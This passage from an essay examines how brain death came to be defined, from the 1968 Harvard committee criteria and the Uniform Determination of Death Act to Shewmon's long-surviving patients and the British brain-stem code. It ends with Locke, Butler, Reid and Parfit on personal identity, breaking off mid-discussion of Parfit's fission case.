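The three minutes off the ventilator work as a test because carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and stimulates any surviving breathing centre. An over-ventilated patient would start with too little carbon dioxide and might fail to breathe for that reason alone. The committee therefore required a normal carbon dioxide level at the start, and at least ten minutes on ordinary air beforehand. Medical advisers to the President's Commission later recommended raising the patient's oxygen first, to protect any brain cells still alive.

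Physicians had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2°C and drugs that depress the nervous system, such as barbiturates, because either can make a living brain appear dead. A 1977 study by the US National Institutes of Health showed how much the drug exclusion mattered. Of 187 patients with coma, no breathing and a flat EEG, 185 went on to cardiac arrest, and the two survivors had drug intoxication.

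The committee also said that the physician in charge should consult at least one colleague, declare the patient dead and only then turn off the ventilator. The family should be informed but not forced to decide, and physicians involved in a later transplant should take no part in the declaration. The committee wanted death declared first because otherwise doctors would be turning off the ventilator on someone who was, on a strict reading of the law, "still alive".

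The report's criteria have proved reliable for identifying patients who would never wake up. The President's Commission found no one who had met them and regained any brain function. It did find faults in the details. For example, reflexes that run only through the spinal cord often persist or return after the brain has stopped working, and many patients' hearts fail before the 24 hours are up.

The committee said far less about why a patient in this state is dead. It came closest to an argument when it stated that an organ which has stopped working and cannot work again is "for all practical purposes dead". But that is equally true of a kidney, and nobody thinks that a patient on dialysis with two dead kidneys has died. The committee needed a further premise about why the brain is different. It may have thought that the brain had replaced the heart as the body's central organ, but it did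 not say so. It also put "life" in quotation marks when it described a ventilated body, which expresses the conclusion that the patient is dead without supporting it.

The two stated reasons do not fill the gap either. A hospital's need for beds is a reason to want a patient to count as dead, but it has no bearing on whether the patient is dead. The argument from burden also covers too many people. The committee wrote of patients who suffer "permanent loss of intellect", which also describes patients in a vegetative state. These patients breathe without a machine, and one lived for 37 years, so they may need care for far longer than a patient with no brain function. The committee excluded them by confining itself to people with no detectable activity in the central nervous system. It evidently thought the difference mattered, but did not explain why.

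In Bernat and colleagues' later terms, the committee supplied tests and a criterion but no definition of death. Its members knew they disagreed. According to De Georgia, Schwab urged Beecher not to redefine death and to settle only what counted as irreversible coma. Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in his copy of a draft and wrote "death" instead. Beecher wavered, and the published report kept both ideas, with "irreversible coma" in its title and "brain death" in its subtitle. Robert Truog, a Harvard ethicist and intensive-care doctor, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018) that the committee had been confident about the loss of consciousness but tentative about calling it death.

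### Organs or beds

Since the report contains so little argument, historians have looked for its motives in the committee's files. Giacomini (1997), in *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, concluded that transplant interests had particularly influenced the final criteria, and that kidneys had perhaps mattered more than hearts. The drafts strongly support this. An April 1968 draft contains a warning that merely defining brain death "would not advance the cause of organ transplantation", and a June draft refers to a great need for the organs of the hopelessly comatose. The dean objected that readers would think the committee was redefining death to get organs, and he suggested the milder wording about controversy that appears in the published report. Murray had written to Beecher that patients were "stacked up in every hospital in Boston" waiting for kidneys, and Beecher used almost the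 same phrase to the dean.

De Georgia thinks it a mistake to treat organ supply as the main cause of the report. Schwab was already using brain criteria to declare death in 1954, when kidney transplantation had barely begun. Beecher's first letter to the dean was about desperate efforts to save the dying, which sometimes rescued only a body without a working brain. The historian Gary Belkin found that Massachusetts General Hospital treated 66 hopelessly comatose patients in 1954 and 398 in 1964, so the shortage of beds was real. Belkin also connects the report to Beecher's 1966 exposure of 22 studies in which researchers unethically put patients at risk. Beecher came to see pointless treatment as a similar intrusion on people who could not refuse it.

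Eelco Wijdicks, a neurologist who studied the committee's correspondence, judged that the transplant doctors had changed little of substance. Raymond Adams, one of the neurologists who drafted the criteria, had objected at the time to using the need for organs as an argument. When Wijdicks interviewed Adams, Murray and the ethicist Ralph Potter decades later, all three denied that transplantation had been implicit in their discussions. Four of the five people Belkin interviewed said the same, but the neurosurgeon William Sweet disagreed. These interviews are weaker evidence than the letters of 1968, because by then the participants knew of the accusation and had reputations to protect.

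The criteria both helped and hindered the supply of organs. By making the EEG optional, the committee allowed hospitals without the equipment to declare death and so to supply organs. The 24-hour wait reduced the supply, because some potential donors' hearts would stop before it ended. Giacomini adds that the committee tried and failed to keep transplant surgeons eligible to take part in the diagnosis.

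Veatch (2018), in *Would a Reasonable Person Now Accept the 1968 Harvard Brain Death Report?*, offers an explanation that fits most of this evidence. Robert Veatch, then a graduate student mentored by Beecher and Potter, recalls that people did not clearly distinguish when to stop treatment from when someone had died. Calling the patients dead seemed to make it legitimate to stop treatment, and the committee noticed that it would also make organs easier to obtain. Doctors had few other ways to stop treatment. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, points out that no American court had yet established that a surrogate could end life support for a living patient. The New Jersey Supreme Court did so in 1976, in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was in a vegetative state.

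The Quinlan ruling makes the committee's original motive less important than it may seem. Once doctors could lawfully withdraw a ventilator from a living patient, they no longer needed to declare anyone dead to free a bed or spare a family. A surgeon who wanted to remove a beating heart still needed a declaration of death, because the dead donor rule allows vital organs to be taken only from the dead. Even if the committee had cared mainly about hopeless treatment, organ donation soon became the practice that depended most on its conclusion. Doctors still used brain criteria for other purposes, though. In the President's Commission's survey of hospitals, only six of the 36 patients whom doctors declared dead by these criteria became donors.

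### From Kansas to the Uniform Act

The committee thought no new statute was necessary. American courts treated the time of death as a question of fact and relied on doctors to answer it, so the committee expected the law to follow once the profession agreed. Beecher distrusted legislation and later warned against the "crippling power of the courts" in a changing field.

Surgeons were already at legal risk. In May 1968, three months before the report appeared, doctors at the Medical College of Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall. He had arrived about twenty hours earlier, and his family had not consented. They sued for wrongful death, but the surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker's neurological condition meant he was already dead. Clinton describes this as the first time an American court accepted the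 loss of brain function as death.

The Kansas Supreme Court had reaffirmed the old standard in 1967, and the transplant programme at the University of Kansas asked for a change. In 1970, before the verdict, the legislature passed a statute with two standards for death. Under the first, a person was dead if heartbeat and breathing were absent and attempts at resuscitation seemed hopeless. Under the second, a person was dead if there was no spontaneous brain function and further attempts at resuscitation or support seemed bound to fail. The second also required doctors to pronounce death before they stopped artificial support or removed a vital organ.

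Critics complained that Kansas seemed to have created two kinds of death, one for most people and a more convenient one for donors. In 1972 the lawyer Alexander Capron and the physician Leon Kass proposed a shorter statute that never mentioned transplantation. Doctors would determine death by the heart and lungs unless a machine made that impossible, in which case they would use the brain. Several states adopted versions of it. In 1975 the American Bar Association recommended a statute based on the brain alone, although doctors pronounced nearly all deaths by the heart and lungs.

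By 1981, 27 states had statutes, but they differed in when they recognised brain death. In February of that year, doctors in Connecticut found that Melanie Bacchiochi had lost all brain function. Connecticut recognised brain death only for transplantation, so her physician could have declared her dead if she had been a donor. Because she was not, he was afraid to turn off the ventilator. In other states, men on trial for murder argued that the doctors who disconnected their victims from ventilators had killed them.

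The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for the states, settled on a common text with the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association. This was the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980). The Conference approved it in the summer of 1980, and the President's Commission recommended it to every state in July 1981. Under the Act, an individual "is dead" after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must determine death by accepted medical standards, which the Act does not specify.

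The President's Commission explained several of these words. The drafters wrote "all functions of the entire brain" to exclude patients like Quinlan. They wrote "is dead" because the older phrase "shall be considered dead" implied that such a person might really be alive. They chose "functions" over "activity" because scattered cells can stay active after an organ has stopped working. Some critics wanted the law to require the destruction of the brain, since a brain that still exists might in theory recover. The Commission compared this to Winslow's demand for putrefaction and replied that nobody waits for a stopped heart to decay, so the standard for the brain should be no stricter.

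The word "irreversible" was a more flexible choice. The Commission observed that many people who had died of heart failure fifty years earlier would not have met the standard in a hospital in 1981, because their hearts could have been treated. The Commission saw this flexibility as an advantage, because legislators would not have to rewrite the law whenever medicine improved.

The Commission had considered several definitions of death, some based on the body's integration, some on consciousness or personal identity, and one on the soul's departure. It had reservations about all of them but thought that people who held any of these views could accept the Act, with the possible exception of those who believed that life simply is the flow of air and blood. By leaving the definition open, the drafters won wide support. According to Clinton, the Act is now law in 37 states, although an attempt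 to revise it stalled in 2023. She argues that the drafters only postponed the philosophical dispute.

### Discovery or decision

The change from heart to brain as the basis for determining death depended on real discoveries. Schwab and others established that patients with certain signs never recovered and that their brains were destroyed. Without the ventilator, though, there would have been no such patients to study, and the question would hardly have arisen. Giacomini warns against concluding that the ventilator determined the answer. Researchers argued through the 1960s about which features belonged to the condition, and some of these disputes outlasted the Harvard report. British medical authorities decided in 1976 that the death of the brain stem was enough, so a patient with some remaining electrical activity in the cortex could count as dead in Britain but not in the United States.

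The French cases of 1959 show most clearly that the medical facts did not settle whether patients without brain function were dead. Mollaret and Goulon knew that their patients had no brain function and would go into cardiac arrest within days, but they took this to mean that death was coming. In 1968 the Harvard committee used much the same findings as grounds for declaring death. No experiment in the years between had shown that Mollaret and Goulon were wrong.

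Bouchut had also persuaded people to accept an earlier sign of death than the one they were used to, but his critics could check his claim by leaving the body alone. A person wrongly declared dead might revive, and a corpse would decay. Waiting could not settle the argument of 1968. If a patient's brain died on Monday and doctors kept the ventilator on until the heart stopped on Thursday, they would confirm that recovery had been impossible since Monday, but they would still not know whether the patient had died on Monday or on Thursday.

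## The view that brain death is the death of the organism

According to the theory behind current American law, a patient whose brain died on Monday died that day, even if the heart kept beating until Thursday. Its defenders add that this conclusion required no change in the meaning of "death". If they are right, the ventilator only hid a familiar event, which doctors found another way to detect, and it never caused an ontological crisis.

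Bernat and colleagues wrote in 1981 that the loss of all brain function "has always been an implicit criterion of death". Their argument starts from how people already used the word "death". Some cells in a corpse stay alive for hours, but nobody waits for the last of them to die before calling the person dead. Death must therefore be the end of the organism as a whole, even if some of its parts outlast it. People also say "my dog died last week" in the same sense as "Mr Jones died last night". Bernat and colleagues took this to show that death is a biological event, so it cannot consist in losing something that only humans have.

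Bernat and colleagues also considered the signs doctors checked before ventilators existed. Doctors looked for any response, movement or breathing, tested whether the pupils reacted to light, and listened to the heart. All these signs except the heartbeat depend directly on the brain, and a stopped heart destroys the brain within minutes. A doctor in 1850 could have been testing the brain without thinking of it that way, just as people talked about water for thousands of years before chemists worked out what it was made of. The chemists' discovery did not change what "water" meant. On the most favourable reading, Bernat and colleagues were likewise claiming to have found out what death is, without changing what "death" means.

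### The argument and the severed head

The argument has three steps.

1. Death is the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole.
2. A human organism functions as a whole only while its brain integrates the other parts, which means coordinating them so that they work as one body.
3. A human being therefore dies when the whole brain irreversibly stops functioning, whatever the other organs are still doing.

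The President's Commission, which accepted much the same argument in 1981, explained the second step by describing the heart, lungs and brain as a triangle "with the brain at its apex". If any one of them stops for good, the others soon follow, and the body no longer regulates itself or responds to its surroundings. The Commission thought that breathing and heartbeat were a "window" through which doctors could see whether the whole system was working, rather than life itself. A ventilator makes these signs unreliable, so doctors must examine the brain instead.

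People also need a liver and skin to stay alive, so the Commission had to explain why the brain was special. It admitted that singling out the brain was a choice, but argued that the choice was justified because the brain regulates the other organs and its loss immediately devastates the whole body. Critics also pointed out that some patients without brain function kept a steady temperature and blood pressure in intensive care, and argued that these patients were dying but not yet dead. The Commission replied that a ventilator replaces only the work of the diaphragm and chest muscles, not the many functions of the brain stem, so what remains is "merely a group of artificially maintained subsystems", a phrase from Bernat and colleagues. An iron lung is different because it lets a polio patient's body work as a whole again.

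The Commission compared brain death with decapitation. If doctors stopped the bleeding from a headless body and kept its heart beating by pumping air into its lungs, hardly anyone would call the body a living human being. A patient whose brain receives no blood is in much the same state, except that the dead brain is still inside the skull.

This comparison persuades many people, but it gives little support to the second step. A headless body has lost its mind as well as the organ that coordinated it. Someone who defines death as the loss of the mind will therefore also call it dead, but for a different reason, just as the two maps in the toy example gave the same result for every ordinary death. A better test is to find a body that has lost the brain's control and see whether its organs stop working together.

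### Bodies that did not fall apart

The Commission expected such bodies to deteriorate quickly, since an adult's heart usually stopped within ten days. Alan Shewmon, a paediatric neurologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been taught the same. In his *Response to the Council's White paper* (2007), testimony to a presidential advisory body, he described the patient who changed his mind in 1992. A 14-year-old boy had jumped onto the hood of a slowly moving car, fallen and hit his head on the concrete. Within four days he met the criteria for brain death. His parents, who were deeply religious, would not accept that he was dead. They and the doctors agreed to withdraw everything except the ventilator and basic fluids for 48 hours, and to take the outcome as a sign of God's will.

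The boy's heart was still beating after 48 hours. The hospital moved him to a nursing home, whose staff had never admitted someone who was legally dead. They consulted Shewmon, who examined the boy and confirmed the diagnosis. The boy began puberty in this condition, and his heart stopped on the 63rd day, after untreated pneumonia.

For *Chronic "Brain Death"* (1998), Shewmon then searched more than 12,000 medical and other sources for other patients formally diagnosed as brain dead whose bodies had survived for at least a week. He found about 175, of whom 56 had enough information for analysis. Half of the 56 survived for more than a month and four for more than a year. Some of these survivals ended only because doctors withdrew support, so Shewmon counted these patients as survivors up to the withdrawal and then left them out of the calculation. On this basis, about half the patients would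 have survived the first two or three months if treatment had continued. Younger patients survived longer, as did those whose illness had damaged only the brain. He concluded that survival depended mainly on the condition of the rest of the body.

The longest case was a boy known as T.K., who caught meningitis at four and a half and lost all brain function by his second day in hospital. His body lived for another twenty and a half years, more than half of that time at home. He grew to 75 kilograms with normal proportions. His blood pressure did not collapse when he was upright, and he recovered from pneumonia with ordinary antibiotics. His carers gave him food and fluid through a tube, and his body kept its salts and water in balance without frequent monitoring.

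In a 2001 paper, Shewmon listed functions that continue without the brain in at least some of these patients. The President's Council on Bioethics, to which he testified, reproduced the list in *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008). The list includes healing wounds, fighting infections and running a fever, removing waste, and balancing the supply and use of energy. Body temperature stays fairly steady, though below normal and with the help of blankets. Children grow and reach puberty. When surgeons cut into a patient to remove organs, the heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones respond. Pregnant patients can carry a fetus. A 2003 survey by Powner and Bernstein found eleven cases in which doctors had supported a pregnant woman's body after brain death, for between 36 hours and 107 days.

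Each item on the list requires several organs to work together. Healing a cut, for instance, involves blood cells, vessels, bone marrow and clotting factors that the liver helps maintain. Shewmon argued that integration arises from the interaction of the parts and that no single organ controls it. In a healthy body, the brain makes this interaction more stable but does not create it.

### A conscious patient with the same body

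Shewmon's other argument, which does not depend on rare survivors, compares brain death with injuries that cut through the spinal cord high in the neck. Such an injury disconnects the brain from most of the body. The patient is paralysed and cannot breathe unaided, and blood pressure and temperature become unstable. Shewmon reviewed the medical literature on both conditions and found that their effects on the body were almost identical. One difference is that a spinal injury leaves the vagus nerve connecting the brain stem to the heart and other organs, because this nerve does not pass through the spinal cord. But doctors sometimes block it with drugs when they treat these patients.

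The patient with the cut spinal cord may be awake and mouthing words to visitors. If a body needs the brain's control in order to be an organism, this patient is, as Shewmon put it, a consciousness in a non-organism. Almost nobody would accept that. Defenders of the view can reply that the patient is obviously alive because he is conscious, and that his brain still sends some hormones into his blood. But if they rely on his consciousness, they are no longer arguing that the body's integration makes the difference.

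General anaesthesia raises a similar problem. In his slides *Is a Brain Dead Body an Organism*, Shewmon considers an anaesthetic that temporarily suppresses all brain function. The brain then doesn't coordinate the body, yet everyone agrees that the patient is alive. One could reply that the brain keeps its capacity to coordinate the body. That distinguishes the anaesthetised patient from the dead one, but it implies that a body can go without the brain's coordination for a time and still be an organism.

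### Rare, mistaken or propped up

Wijdicks and Bernat called the cases in the 1998 analysis "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". Shewmon had deliberately collected long survivors, so his figures cannot show how common long survival is. A later meta-analysis, *Taking the pulse of brain death*, comes closer to supplying a denominator. It covers 1,610 patients whose bodies received continued support after the diagnosis, in studies from 1969 to 2021. They survived eight days on average, which fits the Commission's figure well.

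Averages like this depend on how long and how intensively doctors treat their patients. Doctors seldom go on treating a patient they have declared dead, so the expectation of early collapse is partly self-fulfilling. The neurologist Ronald Cranford thought that a proper trial, with full support for months or years, would be morally indefensible. But the second step is a claim about what an organism cannot do without, so one clear exception is enough to refute it, however rare.

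Critics also suspected that some of the long survivors had not been brain dead. The later meta-analysis did find nine misdiagnoses. In eight, some finding conflicted with the guidelines, though the patient was still certain to die. The ninth patient, a newborn, fully recovered. T.K.'s diagnosis is open to this challenge because he never had the formal breathing test. The diagnostic guidelines of the time did not cover children under five. But the other evidence that he was brain dead is very strong, so his case would need explaining even if all the others were discarded. He took no breath during pauses of up to a minute off the ventilator, and four EEGs over more than eleven years were flat. An autopsy of the skull's contents found calcified material with no recognisable brain structures and no neurons.

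A third reply is that machines and nurses integrated T.K.'s body. He needed both, but the ventilator supplied air and the feeding tube supplied food. Neither regulated how much salt his kidneys kept or made his legs grow at the same rate. A patient with polio needs comparable support, and the Commission counted that patient as an organism.

Shewmon's evidence defeats the version of the second step that Bernat and colleagues used in 1981, though it does not prove that T.K. was alive, since one could still define an organism in a way that excludes him. Several defenders of brain death have accepted that this version fails. Some of them, writing in the online journal Public Discourse, agreed that Shewmon had shown the usual argument to be unsound but kept the criterion on other grounds. Germain Grisez, whose 1979 book with Joseph Boyle the Commission had quoted in support of integration, also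 changed his argument. In 2012 he and Patrick Lee argued that a human being is essentially an animal able to sense or to develop that ability. On this view, a human being has died if the body has completely lost that capacity, even if its organs still work together.

### The Council's substitute

The President's Council presented both sides in its 2008 report. One side held that there was enough doubt to treat patients without brain function as living. The other defended brain death, which the Council preferred to call "total brain failure", but gave up the claim that the brain integrates the body. This side proposed instead that an organism remains a whole as long as it does the *fundamental vital work* of preserving itself through exchange with its surroundings.

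Unlike a stone, an animal has to obtain air, water and food to go on existing. According to the Council, this work requires openness to the surroundings, the ability to act on them, and a felt need that drives the animal to act. Ordinary breathing involves all three. Carbon dioxide builds up, the body registers a need for air, and the diaphragm contracts to draw air in. A ventilator moves the same air without any effort or drive from the patient.

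On this account, either consciousness or unaided breathing is enough to show that a patient is alive. The patient with the cut spinal cord is alive because he is conscious, and a patient in a vegetative state is alive because she breathes and opens her eyes. If consciousness and unaided breathing are both irreversibly lost, the organism has died, even if its wounds still heal. The Council could therefore accept every item on Shewmon's list and still consider the patient dead.

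It is less clear why healing and digestion do not count as vital work. T.K.'s gut took in food, and his immune system responded to bacteria from outside and destroyed them. The Council might say that these are activities of parts, while the drive to breathe belongs to the whole animal. But that drive also comes from a part, a group of cells in the brain stem that responds to carbon dioxide. The Council said the need for air does not have to be consciously felt, since a comatose patient may still try to breathe. If an unfelt need is enough, it is hard to see why a kidney's response to dehydration differs in kind.

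A fetus creates another difficulty, because it is a living organism before it breathes or becomes conscious. Defenders can reply that it gets what it needs through the placenta, but then exchange with the surroundings need not involve breathing or awareness, and T.K.'s body arguably had some exchange of that kind too.

Shewmon raised a more practical objection when he testified on a draft of the report. He described a 15-year-old girl with a brain tumour who was on a ventilator and had failed a breathing test. She still closed her right eye when someone touched it and coughed weakly when nurses cleared her airway, so the standard tests did not allow doctors to declare her dead. Shewmon thought the draft's proposal implied that she was dead. The published report limits its argument to patients with total brain failure and counts responses such as recoiling from pain as openness to the world.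 That may protect her, but it means that a blink matters more than twenty years of growth in deciding whether a patient is alive.

### Water balance and the 2023 guideline

The hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain, helps control how much water the body keeps. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus triggers the release of antidiuretic hormone, which makes the kidneys hold water back. If this control fails, the patient passes large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. T.K. developed it on his second day in hospital. Many patients who meet every bedside test for brain death do not develop it, because part of the hypothalamus is still working.

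Some patients diagnosed as brain dead still have brains that control the body's water. This is awkward for the integration argument, because such control is a clear example of the brain regulating the organism. It is also awkward for the law, because the Uniform Determination of Death Act requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain".

Some defenders dismiss what remains as the mere activity of a few cells. The Commission said that cell activity matters only when it has some significance for the organism as a whole, and stable water balance plainly does. Others say that the function isn't critical, because doctors can replace the hormone, or that a bedside examination cannot detect it. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* (2021) argues that these distinctions exist only to save the tests, and that a doctor can detect the function at the bedside by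 noticing that the patient is not passing too much urine. It also asks why a reaction of the pupils to light should count as a sign of integration if hormonal control does not. I find no good answer in the integration theory.

 

American doctors now follow a guideline that four medical societies issued in 2023, and Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) sets out its requirements. The patient must have a known, catastrophic brain injury and a body temperature of at least 36°C. The bedside examination is much like the Harvard committee's, but it allows for spinal cord reflexes. In the breathing test, doctors stop mechanical ventilation but keep supplying oxygen. The patient must make no effort to breathe while carbon dioxide in the blood rises to at least 60 millimetres of mercury, and at least 20 above its starting level. The guideline advises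 against using an EEG even as a supporting test, although the Harvard committee had recommended one.

The same guideline allows doctors to declare death even if the patient's hypothalamus is still regulating hormones. Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025), in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, argue that this directly conflicts with state laws modelled on the Act. They want to keep the legal standard and make doctors test for what it requires. Doctors who defend the guideline can point out that Nevada has written the neurologists' guidelines into its law. They can also point to the Act's other clause, which leaves the method to "accepted medical standards", but a clause about how to establish that all functions have stopped does not obviously let doctors decide that some functions don't count.

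Bernat has since moved towards a criterion that fits the tests better. In *Refinements in the Organism as a Whole Rationale for Brain Death* (2019), he suggested replacing the loss of the whole brain with the loss of the "brain as a whole". A patient could then be dead while a few brain regions still worked, provided the brain had stopped functioning as a unit, much as cells go on living in a corpse. He acknowledged that the idea was still vague.

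### The British formula

British doctors avoid the problem of the hypothalamus because their current code does not require every brain function to stop. In *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges defines death as permanently losing both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Both depend on the brain stem, because it contains the breathing centre and a network of cells that keeps the rest of the brain awake runs through it. A patient whose brain stem permanently stops working therefore loses both capacities.

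The code applies this one definition to every death. Doctors may confirm death from obvious signs such as decomposition, from the loss of circulation, or by examining the brain stem, as they do for about 1,500 patients a year. The Academy accepts that other functions of the brain and body may continue, provided they do not indicate any form of consciousness. A patient in a vegetative state is alive because she breathes and has periods of wakefulness.

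We still need to explain why these two capacities matter and why a patient must lose both. The code describes death as the loss of characteristics "necessary to the existence of a living human person". If each capacity were necessary, a conscious patient who could not breathe would be dead. The neurologist Christopher Pallis, who did much to win acceptance for the British approach, gave a cultural explanation. He said that losing the capacity for consciousness was much the same as the departure of the conscious soul, and losing the capacity to breathe much the same as losing the breath of life. He was openly rebinding, in the sense used earlier, by attaching what Jewish and Christian tradition had valued in the soul to two functions of the brain stem.

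The President's Council objected that death is universal, so the standard for it should not depend on one culture's beliefs. It chose the same two functions but justified the choice by the needs of animals. It also thought it risky to examine only the brain stem, since further tests can show whether the damage is complete and irreversible. The 2025 code partly addresses this worry by recommending a brain scan when the injury is confined to the brain stem and the region around it, because the upper brain may then be intact.

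### Integration and the vital principle

In 1981, the defenders of brain death gave the brain's integrating activity a role much like that of John Hunter's vital principle. They thought this activity made a body an organism rather than a collection of living parts, and that breath and pulse were only signs of it. Both ideas were also hard to describe. Bernat admitted in 2019 that the organism as a whole, a concept about a century old, "remains better intuited than analyzed".

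Integration is still a much better scientific idea than vital force. It refers to hormones, nerves and feedback that physiologists can measure, and nobody who used it had to believe in anything beyond ordinary matter. Unlike Driesch's entelechy, the claim that the brain was the source of integration also led to a testable prediction, that the body would soon collapse without a brain. T.K.'s case showed that this prediction could fail.

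The Council's 2008 revision is closer to vitalism. It describes the drive to breathe as the organism's "continued impulse to live", which would fit Schweitzer's idea of the will to live. The Council did not propose a new force, and the drive has a known mechanism in the brain stem. But that mechanism alone cannot explain why the drive matters more than the body's other ways of preserving itself. The word "impulse" makes the drive seem more important by suggesting that someone is still trying to live.

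Shewmon's position instead resembles Bichat's in the old dispute. Bichat rejected a single governing soul, and Shewmon rejects a single governing organ, although Shewmon finds life in the way the parts work together and not in the tissues themselves. Both sides of the modern argument also face a version of the problem posed by Abernethy's amputated leg, whose cells must have interacted in some ways even though the leg was not an organism. Some integration is therefore not enough to make something an organism, and physiologists cannot measure how much is enough until someone decides what the measurement is for.

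Ethical judgments depended more on integration than they ever had on vital force. Abernethy's contemporaries did not use the vital principle to decide whether they were killing someone. After 1981, the claim that a patient's body had lost its integration supported the judgment that a surgeon could remove the heart without killing the patient. Yet many doctors who accept that judgment do not seem to rely on the claim. Shewmon found that when he pressed colleagues on why brain death was death, they usually ended up saying there was no longer a person there. In *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, the most common justification was likewise the permanent loss of consciousness, and very few neurologists mentioned anything like the organism's vital work.

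## The view that the mind is what mattered: from soul to person

Shewmon's colleagues told him that a brain-dead patient was dead because there was no longer a person there. In the sense they were using, which dates from the end of the seventeenth century, a person is a conscious being who can remember a past and care about a future, and is distinct from both the living body and the soul. Philosophers who think this way hold that people who valued the soul were really valuing the mind, and that the soul was a theory about what kept the mind in existence. One can then drop the theory and attach the value directly to the mind, which is the rebinding described earlier.

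### What the soul was meant to secure

The soul in question is an immaterial thing that thinks and could in principle move from one body to another. (Aquinas, following Aristotle, thought of the soul as the form of a living body, which leads to a different view of death.) Believers in an immaterial soul could explain why an old man is the same individual as the boy he was, though little of the boy's matter and few of his thoughts remain. They could explain why he should answer for what he did when he was young. Plato had argued that something without parts cannot fall apart, so they could also hope that the old man would outlive his body.

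Accountability and survival both seem to depend on identity over time. Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, points out that people take such identity for granted whenever they regret an action, save for old age or blame someone. People who look forward to an afterlife also seem to assume that they will be identical to someone in it. A person who stopped believing in the soul might therefore seem to lose the basis for all these attitudes.

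### Locke's prince and cobbler

In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke distinguished a person from a human animal, which he called a "man". He argued that a mass of matter stays the same only while it keeps the same particles, but an oak remains the same oak as it grows and loses branches because one organised life continues through the changing matter. He thought the same was true of animals, including humans. He defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same being at different times. Because it does this through consciousness, he concluded that a person extends as far back as its consciousness of past actions.

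Locke imagined the soul of a prince, carrying the prince's memories, entering the body of a cobbler whose own soul had just left. Everyone can see, Locke wrote, that the man in the cobbler's body would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince did. But he would not be the same man as the prince, and the neighbours would still take him for the cobbler.

The soul and the memories move together in this story, so it cannot show which of them makes the person. Locke separated them in other cases. He imagined a body with two consciousnesses that share no memories, one active by day and the other by night. He thought the day-man and the night-man would be two persons even if they shared a single soul. Conversely, if the consciousness of past actions could pass from one soul to another, two souls could make one person. Having the same soul is therefore neither sufficient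 nor necessary for being the same person. Locke thought that consciousness probably did belong to an immaterial soul, but his account of persons did not depend on it.

Locke also meant his account to explain accountability. He called "person" a "forensic term", one used in assigning actions and the credit or blame for them. He thought that punishing Socrates awake for thoughts that only Socrates asleep had been aware of would be as unjust as punishing one twin for what the other did. Human courts punish a drunkard for acts he cannot remember, Locke explained, because they cannot tell whether he has really forgotten. On Judgment Day, when all secrets are known, nobody would have to answer for something he knew nothing about. Survival after death required only that the same consciousness continue, in whatever body. When Shadwell told the Court of Chancery in 1822 that a materialist could believe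 in a last judgment, he was using an argument that Locke had made respectable.

Locke saw a serious danger that a person might seem to remember doing something that someone else had done, and be punished for it. He could find nothing in the nature of thinking things to rule this out, and trusted that God, being good, would not allow it. But if such a memory would be mistaken, something other than the memory must determine who performed the action.

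### The circularity objection

In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), Joseph Butler turned this difficulty into a famous objection. He thought it self-evident that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". If a woman seems to remember being the bride at what was in fact her sister's wedding, she is not really remembering it. To tell a real memory from an apparent one, we must already know whether the person who has it is the person who had the experience, so memory cannot be what makes them the same person. Butler also feared that if the self was only a succession of conscious moments, nobody had more reason to care about his own future life than about a stranger's.

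Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, added a different objection later in the century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* quotes his story of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard as an officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. If memory is what makes someone the same person over time, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the boy. But the general has no memory of being the boy, so he is not the boy.

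Reid's objection is easier to answer. Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, distinguished psychological *connectedness*, meaning direct links such as a memory of an experience, from psychological *continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of such links. The boy is connected to the officer and the officer to the general, so the boy is continuous with the general even if no direct link joins them. A defender of Locke can therefore say that continuity makes them the same person. However, this creates a problem for Locke's theory of punishment, since the general is now the person who robbed the orchard even though he knows nothing about it.

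To answer Butler, Parfit used an idea from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Someone has a *q-memory* of an experience if he has a belief about it that feels like a memory, if somebody had the experience, and if the belief depends on the experience in the way that ordinary memories do. Ordinary memories are q-memories of one's own experiences. But the definition does not require that the person with the q-memory be the one who had the experience, so a theory of identity can use q-memory without assuming identity. If people could acquire q-memories from others, a man asked whether he had heard a piece of music before might have to reply that somebody had, and that it was probably him.

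The reply works as long as we can describe how a memory depends on an experience without saying whose experience it was. We can probably do so by describing how the experience changed a brain and how those changes later produced the memory. This also excludes false memories, a danger Locke had left to God, because they lack the right causal history. But such a history does not guarantee that only one person will inherit a given set of memories.

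### One person becomes two

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that until recently philosophers mostly assumed that identity was the basis of people's concern for their own futures. Parfit challenged this with a case from David Wiggins. He first imagined surgeons moving a man's whole brain into another body. Most people agree, after thinking about it, that the man goes with his brain. People have also survived the destruction of half their brains, so he could presumably survive if surgeons moved only one half and destroyed the other. If they instead moved each half into a different body, two people would wake up, both with his character and seeming to remember his life.

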